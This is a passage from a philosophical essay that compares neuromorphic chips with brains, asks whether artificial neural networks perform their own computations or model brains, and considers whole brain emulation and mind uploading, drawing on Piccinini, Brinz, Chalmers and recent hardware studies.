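Intel's Loihi 2 is also digital, but its circuits are more specialised for updating neurons. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of a fruit fly's whole brain onto 12 of the chips. The brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which the model reduces to 15 million connections by merging synapses that link the same two neurons. Each model neuron has two changing quantities, a voltage and an input that decays over time. To run it on the chips, the researchers had to use numbers with a fixed number of decimal places, round the weights and cap the largest.

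BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg, is closer to the silicon neuron. Each chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits. In each neuron circuit, the voltage across a capacitor corresponds to the membrane voltage. The currents that charge and discharge the capacitor approximately follow the model neuron's equations, so the chip doesn't have to calculate the voltage or divide time into steps. It usually runs a thousand times faster than nervous tissue, so a time constant of 20 milliseconds becomes 20 microseconds.

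The rest of BrainScaleS-2 is partly digital. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) explains that when a neuron's voltage crosses the threshold, its spike is sent as a data packet carrying the neuron's address. According to *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020), each synapse circuit stores an address and a six-bit weight. If an incoming packet's address matches the stored one, the synapse converts the weight into a pulse of current, which changes the next neuron's voltage.

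A fourth kind of hardware uses *memristors*, components whose conductance depends on the current that has passed through them. If signals of 0.2 and 0.1 volts reach memristors with conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, the currents are 0.6 and 0.5 microamps. When these currents flow into the same wire, it carries 1.1 microamps. This is the sum of the inputs, each weighted by a conductance, and it is produced without any circuit for multiplying or adding numerals.

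| Hardware | Spike | Membrane voltage | Synaptic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker2 | Packet with the sender's address | Numeral in memory | Numeral in memory |
| Loihi 2 | Digital message | Numeral in memory | Numeral in memory |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Packet with the sender's address | Voltage across a capacitor | Six-bit numeral that sets the size of a current pulse |
| Memristor array | Depends on the attached neuron circuits | Depends on the attached neuron circuits | Conductance |

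### Does it matter when a spike arrives?

Delaying one signal can change what a circuit of neurons does, but pausing a laptop's model of the circuit doesn't change the model's output. We can use this difference to test whether a machine processes spike trains themselves or only numbers that represent them. The test doesn't neatly separate analog machines from digital ones.

BrainScaleS-2 passes this test. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, explain that its circuits work in continuous time, so they can't simulate different neurons in turn as a processor can. A larger network therefore needs more chips. They describe a system that will link 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons in total, and expect to be able to link at least 120. A spike takes about 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to get from one chip to another. Because the network runs a thousand times faster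 than biological neurons, this is equivalent to a biological delay of 0.9 to 1.3 milliseconds. If engineers ran the neuron circuits at half the speed, the equivalent delay would be half as long, and the network might behave differently. Running a laptop at half speed wouldn't change the behaviour of a network simulated on it.

Between chips, the system even removes the time stamp from each spike, so only the physical intervals between packets convey when neurons fired. Each packet is still a string of digits, but the digits identify the sender, which in a brain is identified by the nerve fibre carrying the spike. A living neuron could not respond to such packets, and the intervals are a thousand times shorter than in a brain. But they are in roughly the right proportions, which is what Piccinini's view seems to require, so I think it is fair to say that BrainScaleS-2 processes spike trains.

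SpiNNaker2 is an intermediate case. A packet's exact arrival time within a step doesn't matter, because the processor leaves the packet until the next step. But if the packet arrives too late for that next step, its effect comes a millisecond late. The processors also don't wait for one another. Scholze and colleagues warn that overloaded processors can get out of phase, so that the chip may not give exactly the same results twice. Pausing one processor could therefore change the result.

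Slowing all the processors together need not change the result. Scholze and colleagues ran a network that recognises hand gestures with steps of 1 millisecond, then at a lower power setting with steps of 3 milliseconds. It was right 92.04% of the time at both settings. SpiNNaker2 is like an analog computer in this respect, since an engineer can halt an analog computer's integrators together but not one at a time. Each processor resembles a box that replaces about a thousand neurons, simulating them internally with numerals and exchanging timed signals with other boxes.

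Loihi 2 may be more like a laptop, even though its circuits are more specialised. Wang and colleagues found that its speed advantage over conventional computers grew when fewer neurons were firing. This suggests that a step takes longer when the network is busy. If so, the chip preserves the number of steps between spikes in the model, but not the relative lengths of the intervals.

This matters only if physical timing is part of the computation. Someone who thinks a simulated spike can be a vehicle of the computation, even when its time is stored as a numeral, has no reason to prefer SpiNNaker2 to Loihi 2, or either to a laptop.

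### Only a difference of degree?

A digital spiking chip may be an ordinary computer with more and smaller processors. SpiNNaker2's processors can run any program that fits in their memory, and Scholze and colleagues used the chip for artificial neural networks that have no spikes. Loihi 2 is flexible too. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports using it to simulate the nervous system of a worm whose 302 neurons Wang and colleagues describe as non-spiking.

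Ordinary computers have meanwhile become more like neuromorphic ones. *Constructive community race* reports that when researchers ran the 77,169-neuron cortical model in NEST on recent processors, each core handled about 700 neurons. On SpiNNaker2, about a thousand neurons share each processor. Any objection to a simulation on the grounds that its neurons share a processor therefore applies at least as strongly to the neuromorphic chip.

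Comparisons of speed and energy don't reveal a sharp boundary either. In van Albada and colleagues' 2018 comparison, the first SpiNNaker machine fell far short of real time. Its designers had intended it to run in real time with steps of 1 millisecond, but the model needed steps of 0.1 milliseconds to be accurate. Other teams have since run the same model on several kinds of hardware. In the table, a synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse:

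| Year | Hardware | Time to simulate one second | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 s | 4.4 µJ |
| 2018 | Ordinary processors, most economical run | 4.6 s | 5.8 µJ |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with new software | 1 s | 0.6 µJ |
| 2022 | Two ordinary processors | 0.67 s | 0.33 µJ |
| 2023 | One graphics card | 0.27 s | 0.074 µJ |
| 2023 | 35 reconfigurable chips | 0.05 s | 0.048 µJ |

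SpiNNaker's improvement in 2019 came from better software and twice as many circuit boards, not from new chips. *Constructive community race* plotted speed against energy and found that the results grouped by date rather than by type of hardware. SpiNNaker's transistors were much older and larger than those in competing hardware, and after adjusting for transistor size, the paper found that specialised machines did have an advantage. Even so, the latest record belongs to commercial processors that were not designed to simulate neurons. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time on Graphcore processors, which spread their memory across the chip.

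Spreading memory across a chip is one of the main ideas in neuromorphic engineering, and it plainly comes in degrees. So do the number of processors and the number of neurons that share each one. This objection is convincing against anyone who thinks a digital chip performs neural computation because it is built like a brain. It has less force against the test based on timing, since engineers can make a machine's parts wait for one another or let each keep its own time, and that choice affects whether a late signal changes the result. (Integrated information theory would need a further analysis of each chip's physical links.)

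A team in Heidelberg adapted the cortical model to BrainScaleS-1, an analog system built on a whole silicon wafer and the predecessor of BrainScaleS-2. The network ran 10,000 times faster than real time and used at most 0.012 microjoules per synaptic event. But the wafer has only 43 million synapse circuits, too few for the full model, so the team had to shrink it. They also had to replace the model's synapse equations with ones that the circuits could implement. An analog machine can run only the equations that its circuits physically implement, whereas a digital machine can run almost any equations, given enough time and memory. This makes the analog machine less convenient, but it also means that its behaviour depends on the physics of its parts in a way that a program's doesn't.

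### What can matching statistics show?

The close statistical match between SpiNNaker and NEST in 2018 showed that SpiNNaker's less flexible arithmetic had not noticeably distorted the network's overall activity. The same kind of comparison had shown that time steps of 1 millisecond were too long.

But a match of this kind is no evidence that either machine processes spike trains. *Constructive community race* notes that a mathematical theory of the network's average activity reproduces the averages and correlations of groups of neurons without simulating any neurons. The correlation measures also stay the same if every synapse in a group has the same weight. One machine in the race doesn't store its synapses, but regenerates each connection from a random seed when it is needed to deliver a spike. A machine could therefore pass much of the test without containing anything like a spike, although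 so far only a direct simulation gives the full range of behaviour across individual neurons.

The fruit fly model is a better test because its wiring comes from a particular animal. In the cortical model, connections are random within certain limits, so no particular neuron has to respond to a particular input. Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons with random spikes averaging 150 per second and looked at which other neurons fired. A few hundred did in a typical run. Exact spike times varied from run to run because the input was random, so the researchers compared each neuron's average firing rate. If the rates match, the simulated sugar signal is reaching the right neurons, but we would still know little about spike times.

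The researchers began with a simulation on a conventional computer, then made a second version that included the chip's rounding and other limits. Agreement between the chip and the second version shows that the chip runs the altered model correctly. It doesn't show whether the altered model still behaves like the original, or whether the original behaves like a fly.

An analog chip can respond differently to the same input. In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) sent the same step of current to one BrainScaleS-2 neuron several times without changing its settings. The first spikes lined up well, but later ones drifted apart because of noise in the circuit. A fair comparison of the chip with neurons therefore has to allow for variability in both. But a similar amount of noise isn't evidence that the chip performs the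 same computation, since engineers could add that noise to a circuit that computes something else.

### Memristors and very simple brains

Brinz comes closest to a favourable view of existing hardware. He concludes that analog chips with memristors are candidates for duplicating neural structures, but only relative to simple models of neural computation.

Brinz first argues that a memristor has a physical property that increases with the weight, as his test for duplicating a computation requires. He says this property is resistance, but conductance fits his requirement better, because the current through a memristor doubles when its conductance doubles and halves when its resistance doubles. Second, he argues that engineers can connect artificial neurons and synapses in the pattern the model describes, so that each neuron directly affects the synapses next to it. In a laptop's memory, by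 contrast, the capacitors that store the activity of two connected neurons are in no closer contact than those of two unconnected ones.

The verdict is limited because Brinz has in mind models that give each neuron a single level of activity, calculated by adding up its weighted inputs and applying a simple function to the total. These models have no membrane voltage, no threshold that resets the neuron and usually no spikes, so a chip could duplicate one perfectly without performing any spiking computation. Brinz's example of a clear duplicate is a machine made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys, in which the position of each lever corresponds to a neuron's activity and the positions of the pulleys correspond to the weights. If this machine counts as duplicating a neural structure, then duplicating one does not bring us much closer to building a brain.

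These chips are also limited in scale, because they usually have far fewer components than large artificial networks have neurons and connections. Real memristors only approximate the ideal component that engineers first described in theory.

We can also apply Brinz's test to spiking models. He regards a duplicate as another system that the same model correctly describes, and BrainScaleS-2 does well by this standard for voltage. Kaiser and colleagues treat its neuron circuit much as a physiologist treats a cell. They injected a current, recorded the voltage, and tried to work out which settings had produced the recording, using a neural network trained on 600,000 earlier experiments. A programmer simulating a neuron on a laptop wouldn't need to do this, because they could look up its parameters.

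The chip does less well on weights. If a weight rises from 31 to 32, it grows by about 3%, but every bit of the stored numeral changes, from 011111 to 100000. The pulse of current that the synapse releases does grow by about 3%, so we could treat the size of the pulse as the weight. The pulse exists only while a spike is arriving, whereas a memristor keeps its conductance between spikes. This difference doesn't seem to matter to the computation, since the next neuron responds only to the current it receives.

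### What do the chips leave out?

Most models on these machines leave out much of the biology. The fly model treats every neuron as a single point with one voltage, gives all connections a delay of 1.8 milliseconds and never changes their weights. Real neurons have branching *dendrites*, which receive signals and can combine them before they reach the cell body. Real neurons also respond to many chemicals. If these processes are part of neural computation, a chip that leaves them out performs only some of that computation, even if its spikes are perfectly timed.

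This is a strong objection to calling any present chip a duplicate of a neural circuit, but it doesn't show that electronics could never duplicate one. *An Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Hardware System Emulating NMDA- and Calcium-Based Non-Linear Dendrites* (2017) describes BrainScaleS circuits that divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, to reproduce some of what dendrites do. Brinz mentions devices that process signals using differences in ion concentration, as neurons do. In 2020, researchers connected an organic device to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection between the device and the cells.

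Brinz thinks that existing technologies between them meet his criteria for duplicating a brain relative to a detailed model, except perhaps the requirement for the right connections, although no single machine meets them all. He may be overestimating the technology. He cites SpiNNaker2 as having up to 10 million hardware neurons, but that is the number of processors planned for the full machine. The neurons they simulate are numerals, without the voltages and currents that his criteria require.

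It's also easier to add biological detail to some machines than to others. On SpiNNaker2, a programmer can include a hormone or a branching dendrite by storing more numbers and writing more rules, if there is enough memory and time. On BrainScaleS-2, every new process needs a circuit that behaves correctly, and the designers have already assigned some of the work to ordinary processors on the same chip. These processors calculate how synapses change with learning and rewrite the weights as numbers. In the study of insect navigation, the processors also simulated the insect's surroundings.

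## Are artificial neural networks computations in their own right or models of brains?

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or *weights*. Phones use such networks to find faces in photographs, and chatbots use them to predict the next word of a text. In most of them, a unit has only a number, called its *activation*, with no voltage or spikes. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* describes the networks as "loosely inspired by the human brain", which seems accurate.

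The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines neural networks as simplified models of the brain, and goes on to list skills that they have learned, such as reading and recognising faces. But modelling a brain and recognising faces are separate achievements, and a network can manage either without the other. It helps to separate three claims about a laptop that runs a network:

1. The laptop performs a digital computation.
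2. The laptop performs the network's own computation.
3. The network models a brain.

Almost nobody disputes that the laptop computes digitally, except people who think, like Searle, that things compute only relative to an observer. The other two claims are more controversial.

### One unit in memory

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies an *activation function* to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that a unit has inputs of 0.75 and 2, with weights of 2 and −0.25. Its activation is

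ReLU(2 × 0.75 − 0.25 × 2) = ReLU(1.5 − 0.5) = 1

If the first input were 0.2, the total would be −0.1 and the activation would be 0.

The laptop stores each of these numbers as it would a simulated neuron's voltage, in 32 bits that give a sign, a power of two and a fraction. To multiply 0.75 by 2, the processor copies both numbers from memory. Since 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹ and 2 is 1 × 2¹, one circuit adds the exponents (−1 and 1) to get 0, while another multiplies 1.5 by 1. A gate compares the signs, which match, so the product is positive. The result is 1.5 × 2⁰, or 1.5. The processor multiplies 2 by −0.25 the same way and gets −0.5.

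Before combining the two products, the processor shifts the digits of the smaller one so that both use the same power of two. It then calculates 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 in binary. To apply ReLU, it only has to check the sign bit and write a zero if the total is negative. A large network repeats these operations billions of times.

We can check the output of an image classifier or a text predictor without comparing the network to a brain. An image classifier usually has one unit for each label in its last layer, and the program reports the label whose unit has the highest activation. If it reports "cat" for a photograph of a cat, the classification is correct. A network that predicts text gives a score to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and we can check the scores against the word that actually comes next. If neuroscientists found that nothing in the visual cortex resembles the image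 classifier, the classifier would still work just as well.

By contrast, a model of a particular cortical circuit has failed if nothing in the cortex behaves as it predicts. A program that simulates a text predictor closely enough to produce its predictions is itself a text predictor. In this respect, text prediction is more like addition than like a storm, which a program can simulate without creating one. This leaves open whether the program understands the text.

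### Is the network itself only simulated?

Brinz argues that most artificial networks are only simulated, because nothing we can measure in a computer's memory rises and falls in proportion to an activation. If the first input in the example rises from 0.75 to 1.25, the unit's activation doubles from 1 to 2. The 32-bit code for 1 contains seven 1s, and the code for 2 contains only one. If a charged capacitor stands for a 1, the number of charged capacitors therefore falls from seven to one. In a mechanical network of levers, the corresponding lever would move twice as far.

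Someone might reply that an activation could be a real property of many capacitors together, just as temperature is a real, measurable property of many molecules but not of any single one. Brinz answers that temperatures have an order from colder to hotter on any scale, whereas bit patterns have an order only under a coding scheme.

But a circuit that multiplies activations, like one that compares a stored voltage with a threshold, responds to the patterns in the same way whatever we take them to mean. Suppose we swap the meanings of the patterns for 1 and 2. When the multiplying circuit receives two copies of the pattern that used to mean 2, it will still produce the pattern for 4, so under the new reading it has multiplied 1 by 1 and got 4. Engineers were free to choose a scheme before they built the circuit, but the finished circuit rules out most of the other schemes.

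Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a more exact test, which resembles Kanai and Ma's in relying on interventions. Let L be a physical or other low-level system, and H the computation it may implement. For every permitted intervention i on L, the test requires that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Run(L_i) is the result of running L after intervention i, τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The equation means that we get the same result whether we intervene on the system L and then translate its resulting state, or translate the intervention and then run the abstract computation H under it.

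A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this works. A network receives two pairs of digits, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, each digit being 0 or 1. It should output 0 if both pairs match or neither does, and 1 if only one of them matches. It has four units in its first layer:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Further units calculate the output:

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

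An obvious algorithm for the task is to check the first pair, check the second, and compare the two results. No single unit in the network records whether the first pair matches, but h₁ and h₂ are equal exactly when it does. The same goes for h₃ and h₄ and the second pair. We can test whether the network follows the algorithm by giving it the digits 1, 0, 1, 1 and changing activations without changing the digits:

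| Intervention on the network | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Corresponding change to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | None |
| h₁ set to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | First check set to "match" |
| h₃ set to 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Second check set to "no match" |
| Both | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | Both checks changed |

In every row, the network's output is the one the algorithm would give after the corresponding change.

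Geiger and colleagues use the test to find out which algorithm a network implements, but we can also use it to find out whether a laptop implements the network. Here, setting h₁ to 0 means changing seven bits in memory from 1 to 0. The processor then calculates y = 0, as the network's equations require, and it would respond correctly to changes in the other activations and weights too. So an activation is a real variable in the machine even though it is encoded, because changing it has the right effects.

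This result depends on which translations we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit, which calculates whether the first pair matches and gets the final answer directly from all four digits. It has no variable for the second pair, but we can infer whether that pair matches from the other two results. Under a sufficiently free translation, this circuit also implements the algorithm, though "setting" the missing variable means changing the rule the circuit uses to calculate its answer rather than fixing the value of any of its parts. A stricter version of the test, *constructive abstraction*, requires a separate group of low-level variables for each variable in the computation. The laptop can pass this version because each activation has its own 32 bits while the program is using it.

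The laptop passes the test only if we set aside interventions on its arithmetic circuits, which all the network's units share. That matters to someone who thinks a mind requires a particular physical structure, but it doesn't affect whether the machine classifies photographs.

Brinz also considers the suggestion that simulated neurons are virtual objects with virtual properties that we can measure. He cites the philosopher Claus Beisbart's objection that a program's calculations don't determine what its virtual objects are. The same calculations might simulate a fire spreading through trees or a disease spreading through patients. This is a good objection to virtual trees, but it is weaker against the units of an artificial network. Anything that weights its inputs, adds them and applies the activation function is such a unit, whatever the numbers stand for.

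Another reason to doubt that these networks are only simulated is that a simulation has a target, such as a forest or a circuit of neurons, but a phone's face detector need not imitate any other network. Its designers trained it as a set of stored numbers, and there may never have been a version with continuously varying activations for it to copy. The equations with real-valued activations idealise the program, much as the addition function idealises Sprevak's pocket calculator. Brinz may still be right that the phone doesn't duplicate a neural computation, but that claim compares the phone with a brain and doesn't show that the phone fails to perform the network's computation.

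### Which networks compute digitally?

Many philosophers used to think that computing requires executing a program. Neural networks posed a problem because they seem to compute without executing programs. Piccinini's *Connectionist Computation* (2007) reports that Martin Roth argued that they do execute programs. The paper instead rejects the view that computing requires executing a program.

In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* (2008), Piccinini argued that some neural networks compute in the classical way. For example, a unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2 fires only if both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. Ordinary digital computers are very large networks of logic gates, and he counted them as neural networks too. Other networks compute in a non-classical way, and still others don't compute at all. He thought brains might well belong to this last group.

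Piccinini was using "compute" in the sense of computability theory, which deals with digital computation. He now uses a broader notion, which in *There Are Many Kinds of Computing Systems* includes networks that operate on analog vehicles. So he can say that brains compute without taking back what he said in 2008.

A network can also be digital without working in steps. In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini points out that many networks compute without following an algorithm, and that some digital devices have internal dynamics that are not discrete. For example, a circuit could receive a string of 0s and 1s as high and low voltages. Its internal voltages would then change continuously until each settled at one of two stable levels, and these levels would be the output. The circuit would map strings of digits to strings of digits without performing a sequence of operations.

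Whether a network computes digitally can also depend on the machine that runs it. A laptop calculates the network's weighted sums from strings of digits, while a memristor array adds electrical currents. If computations differ whenever their vehicles do, the two machines perform different computations even if they give every photograph the same label.

### Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

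A network can perform a task without modelling a brain, but some networks may also be models of brains. Miłkowski (2018), in *From Computer Metaphor to Computational Modeling*, argues that such models should not only fit existing evidence but also make new predictions that experiments can test. Convolutional networks, which engineers based partly on discoveries about the cat's visual cortex, probably have the best claim to meeting this standard.

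Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. They called these *simple cells*. Other cells, which they called *complex cells*, respond to an edge at a particular angle over a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a similar arrangement into an artificial network, the neocognitron, and later convolutional networks kept the basic idea.

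A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a *filter*, at every position in an image. Suppose the filter has weights of −1 and 1, and one row of an image has brightnesses of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The filter gives 0, 1 and 0 for the three neighbouring pairs, so it responds only at the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves so that the row is 0, 1, 1 and 1, the filter gives 1, 0 and 0. Another unit takes the largest of the three results, which is 1 in both cases, so it responds wherever the edge falls, rather like a complex cell.

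Convolutional networks have only a limited resemblance to brains. A network can apply one filter across a whole image because the program can reuse the same stored weights at each position, whereas neurons that respond to different parts of a scene have their own synapses. The networks also usually lack spikes, and they learn from far more labelled pictures than any animal sees.

Artificial neural networks can predict the activity of real neurons. In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared a network trained to recognise objects with recordings from monkeys looking at the same images. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. For each recording site, the researchers found the weighted combination of the network's units that best matched the responses to some of the images, then used it to predict the responses to others.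 The predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the responses that was not due to noise. The researchers had not used neural recordings to train the network itself. Networks that were better at recognising objects generally also made better predictions.

Later work has made this harder to interpret. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that as networks became more accurate at classifying images, they had become worse at predicting responses in this region. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks with human brain scans. They found that convolutional networks and *transformers*, a very different design first developed for language, predicted the scans about equally well when other factors were the same. The training images mattered more. If very different networks make equally good predictions, the predictions are weak evidence that the brain works like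 any one of them.

Language models raise a similar problem. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best of them could predict nearly all the explainable variation in some recordings of people's brains as they read sentences. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the recordings in 2024. Recordings made close together in time tend to be alike, and the earlier method had allowed them to be split between the training and test data. When Feghhi and colleagues split the data the same way, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

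Networks and people can also recognise the same pictures by different means. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks a picture of a cat whose fur had been replaced with elephant skin. People usually identified such pictures by shape, but standard networks often relied on texture and classified the cat as an elephant. A network might therefore match people on ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree, without using the same information.

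### What does the simulation objection apply to?

If a hospital uses a neural network to find tumours in scans, its doctors should care about how many tumours the network misses and how often it raises a false alarm. The objection that the network only simulates a visual cortex, or doesn't even do that, is no criticism of those results. It would be relevant if the manufacturer claimed that the network sees a scan as a radiologist does, or that its success explains how radiologists find tumours.

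In her exchange with Sprevak, Chirimuuta finds it implausible that the brain is the only natural object whose workings a model can reproduce, rather than just simulate, by capturing a few functional relationships. Her argument is a good reason not to treat accurate predictions of neural activity as proof that a network does what the brain does. The two could still share an algorithm, since even very different machines can follow the same one.

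A network and a brain might both decide whether two pairs match by checking each pair and comparing the results. To test this, researchers would have to change the result of one check inside each system and see whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. This takes a few lines of code in the network, but in the brain they would first have to find the neurons that carry the result, then change their activity without disturbing anything else that matters to the task.

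## Would a whole brain emulation have a mind, and what depends on it?

An artificial neural network might share only one algorithm with a brain, but a *whole brain emulation* would have to match a particular brain closely enough to behave as it would, even in situations new to that brain. Nobody has built such an emulation. If someone ever emulated a person, the program would talk about that person's childhood and recognise their friends. Even so, it might not have a mind, and if it did, it might still not be the same person.

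### What would an emulation need?

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave definitions that researchers still use. They treat a brain as a system whose state x changes by a rule f, which also takes account of the input I:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

A program simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, each of its states can be paired with a brain state so that both systems change from state to state by the same rule. To allow for chaos, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker version in which the program's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise.

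The definition says nothing about wires, so a laptop could meet it and still lack the physical connections that integrated information theory requires.

Building an emulation would take three steps. Technicians would first preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices about 50 nanometres thick and image each slice at a resolution of 5 nanometres. This destroys the brain. Software would then trace every neuron through the slices, find its synapses, identify its type and estimate the numbers the model needs, such as synapse strengths. Finally, a computer would run the model together with a simulated body and perhaps simulated surroundings.

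Nobody knows how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from whole brain regions down to quantum interactions. At a workshop in 2007, most of the experts they polled chose levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals in different parts of each cell. They estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second at level 4 and 10²⁵ at level 6, which is ten million times as many.

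Whole brain emulation depends on *scale separation*, which means that there is some level below which the details don't affect what happens above it. Computers have this property, so an emulator can track a chip's bits and ignore its electrons, but turbulent water doesn't, because small eddies change the large ones. If brains are like turbulent water, a program that omits the small details can't be an emulation. Experimenters have changed an animal's decision by stimulating a single neuron, which shows that small events can have large effects. This isn't evidence against scale separation below the level of the cell, since a level 4 model includes every neuron.

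In their roadmap's success criteria, Sandberg and Bostrom list behaving like one particular brain before having experiences and being a continuation of the original person. They leave the last two unexamined because of the conceptual difficulties, so an engineer could meet every criterion they examine without knowing whether the emulation was conscious.

### How far has the work come?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers are better at mapping brains than at recording their activity. They have complete wiring diagrams of the roundworm's nervous system and the adult fruit fly's brain, but the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and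 the recordings that come closest are usually too slow to detect single spikes.

Researchers have built models of all the animals they study most:

| Animal | What the models reproduce | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Basic behaviours of a simulated body, over seconds | Neuropeptides, which carry signals outside synapses |
| Larval zebrafish | Responses in a circuit that controls the eyes; swimming to hold position in a current | Individual spikes and most of the brain |
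| Fruit fly | Responses of neurons involved in feeding and grooming | Most chemical signalling and learning |
| Mouse | Electrical activity in large, detailed models of cortex | The wiring of any particular mouse |
| Human | Roughly the right number of neurons | Real wiring and most of the biology of each cell |

The zebrafish work shows how much a wiring diagram can reveal. One team mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a single fish and used them to build a very simple model that had firing rates instead of spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies across each population of neurons in 20 other fish. But this is a relatively easy case, because the circuit is much the same in every fish. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they prefer to turn left or right, and they keep that preference for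 days. An emulation of a particular fly would have to share its preference, and predicting which neurons respond to sugar doesn't test whether it does.

The mouse models are impressive mainly for their size. In late 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse cortex, so the team inferred plausible connections from general data about cell types and brain regions. The simulation may behave like mouse cortex in general, but it could not contain a particular mouse's memories because its connections were not copied from an individual mouse.

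Lack of data is now a bigger obstacle at this scale than computing power or memory. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern graphics processor can supply, and one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a processor holds. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but very little about the transmitters and receptors that determine what a connection does. Researchers hope to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply the method to mammals, but nobody has yet shown that this will work.

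### Three assumptions behind uploading

People who hope to survive death as an emulation call the process *mind uploading*. Piccinini argued in 2021 that it rests on three assumptions:

1. We can construct realistic computational simulations of human brains.
2. Those simulations would have conscious minds like the ones the brains had.
3. The original person's mind would survive in the simulation.

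He considers the first two implausible and the third false. Uploading fails if any one of them is false, so he needs to refute only one.

According to Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Piccinini doubts the first assumption because the brain's causal mechanisms operate at many levels and are very hard to capture. No current model comes close to a human brain, which supports his doubt but doesn't show that the task is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues think that mapping a mammal's brain is difficult but not fundamentally limited, because there is no time limit on imaging dead tissue. They are much less hopeful about recording all the neurons of a living mammal.

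In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) takes the first assumption, that a computer could copy the brain's causal organisation exactly, as given and asks whether the copy would be conscious. He accepts that if some part of the brain behaves in a way no computer can calculate, no program could match it. His argument is therefore compatible with Piccinini's doubts about feasibility.

They disagree about the second assumption. Chalmers admits that we have no idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but points out that we have no idea how a lump of neurons could be either. Since nobody has found a difference in principle between the two that would explain why only one can have experiences, he thinks we should start by supposing that both can.

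This is a good reply to anyone who finds silicon consciousness absurd just because it is hard to imagine. It is weaker as a positive argument, because although we don't understand how either a brain or a computer could be conscious, each of us knows of at least one conscious brain and nobody knows of a conscious computer. Chalmers therefore relies mainly on the neuron-replacement argument to show that organisation is what matters for consciousness.

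Wang rejects that argument. He thinks consciousness is a *mortal computation*, one that depends on particular hardware and ends when the hardware does. Such a computation needs a constant flow of energy, depends on settings that have adapted to one physical system, and decays as that system wears out. He argues that a silicon part could imitate a neuron's electrical signals for a while, but not the metabolism and self-repair that keep the neuron working with its neighbours.

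The first and third features don't distinguish brains from laptops, which also need power and wear out. The second is more important. Engineers can train an analog chip so that its settings compensate for the quirks of its own circuits, and the same settings may then work badly on another chip. But if the engineers also measured the quirks, a program could include them in its model of the chip. To rule this out for brains, Wang needs to show that no model could include all the quirks that matter. That would mean denying scale separation, and the fact that brains adapt to their own tissue isn't enough to show that scale separation fails.

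### Could an emulation think without being conscious?

So far "mind" has covered both *cognition* and *consciousness*. Cognition includes remembering, recognising, planning and solving problems. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. If an emulated lawyer found a mistake in a contract, the mistake would be real and the client could correct it, but it is much less obvious that the lawyer would feel pleased.

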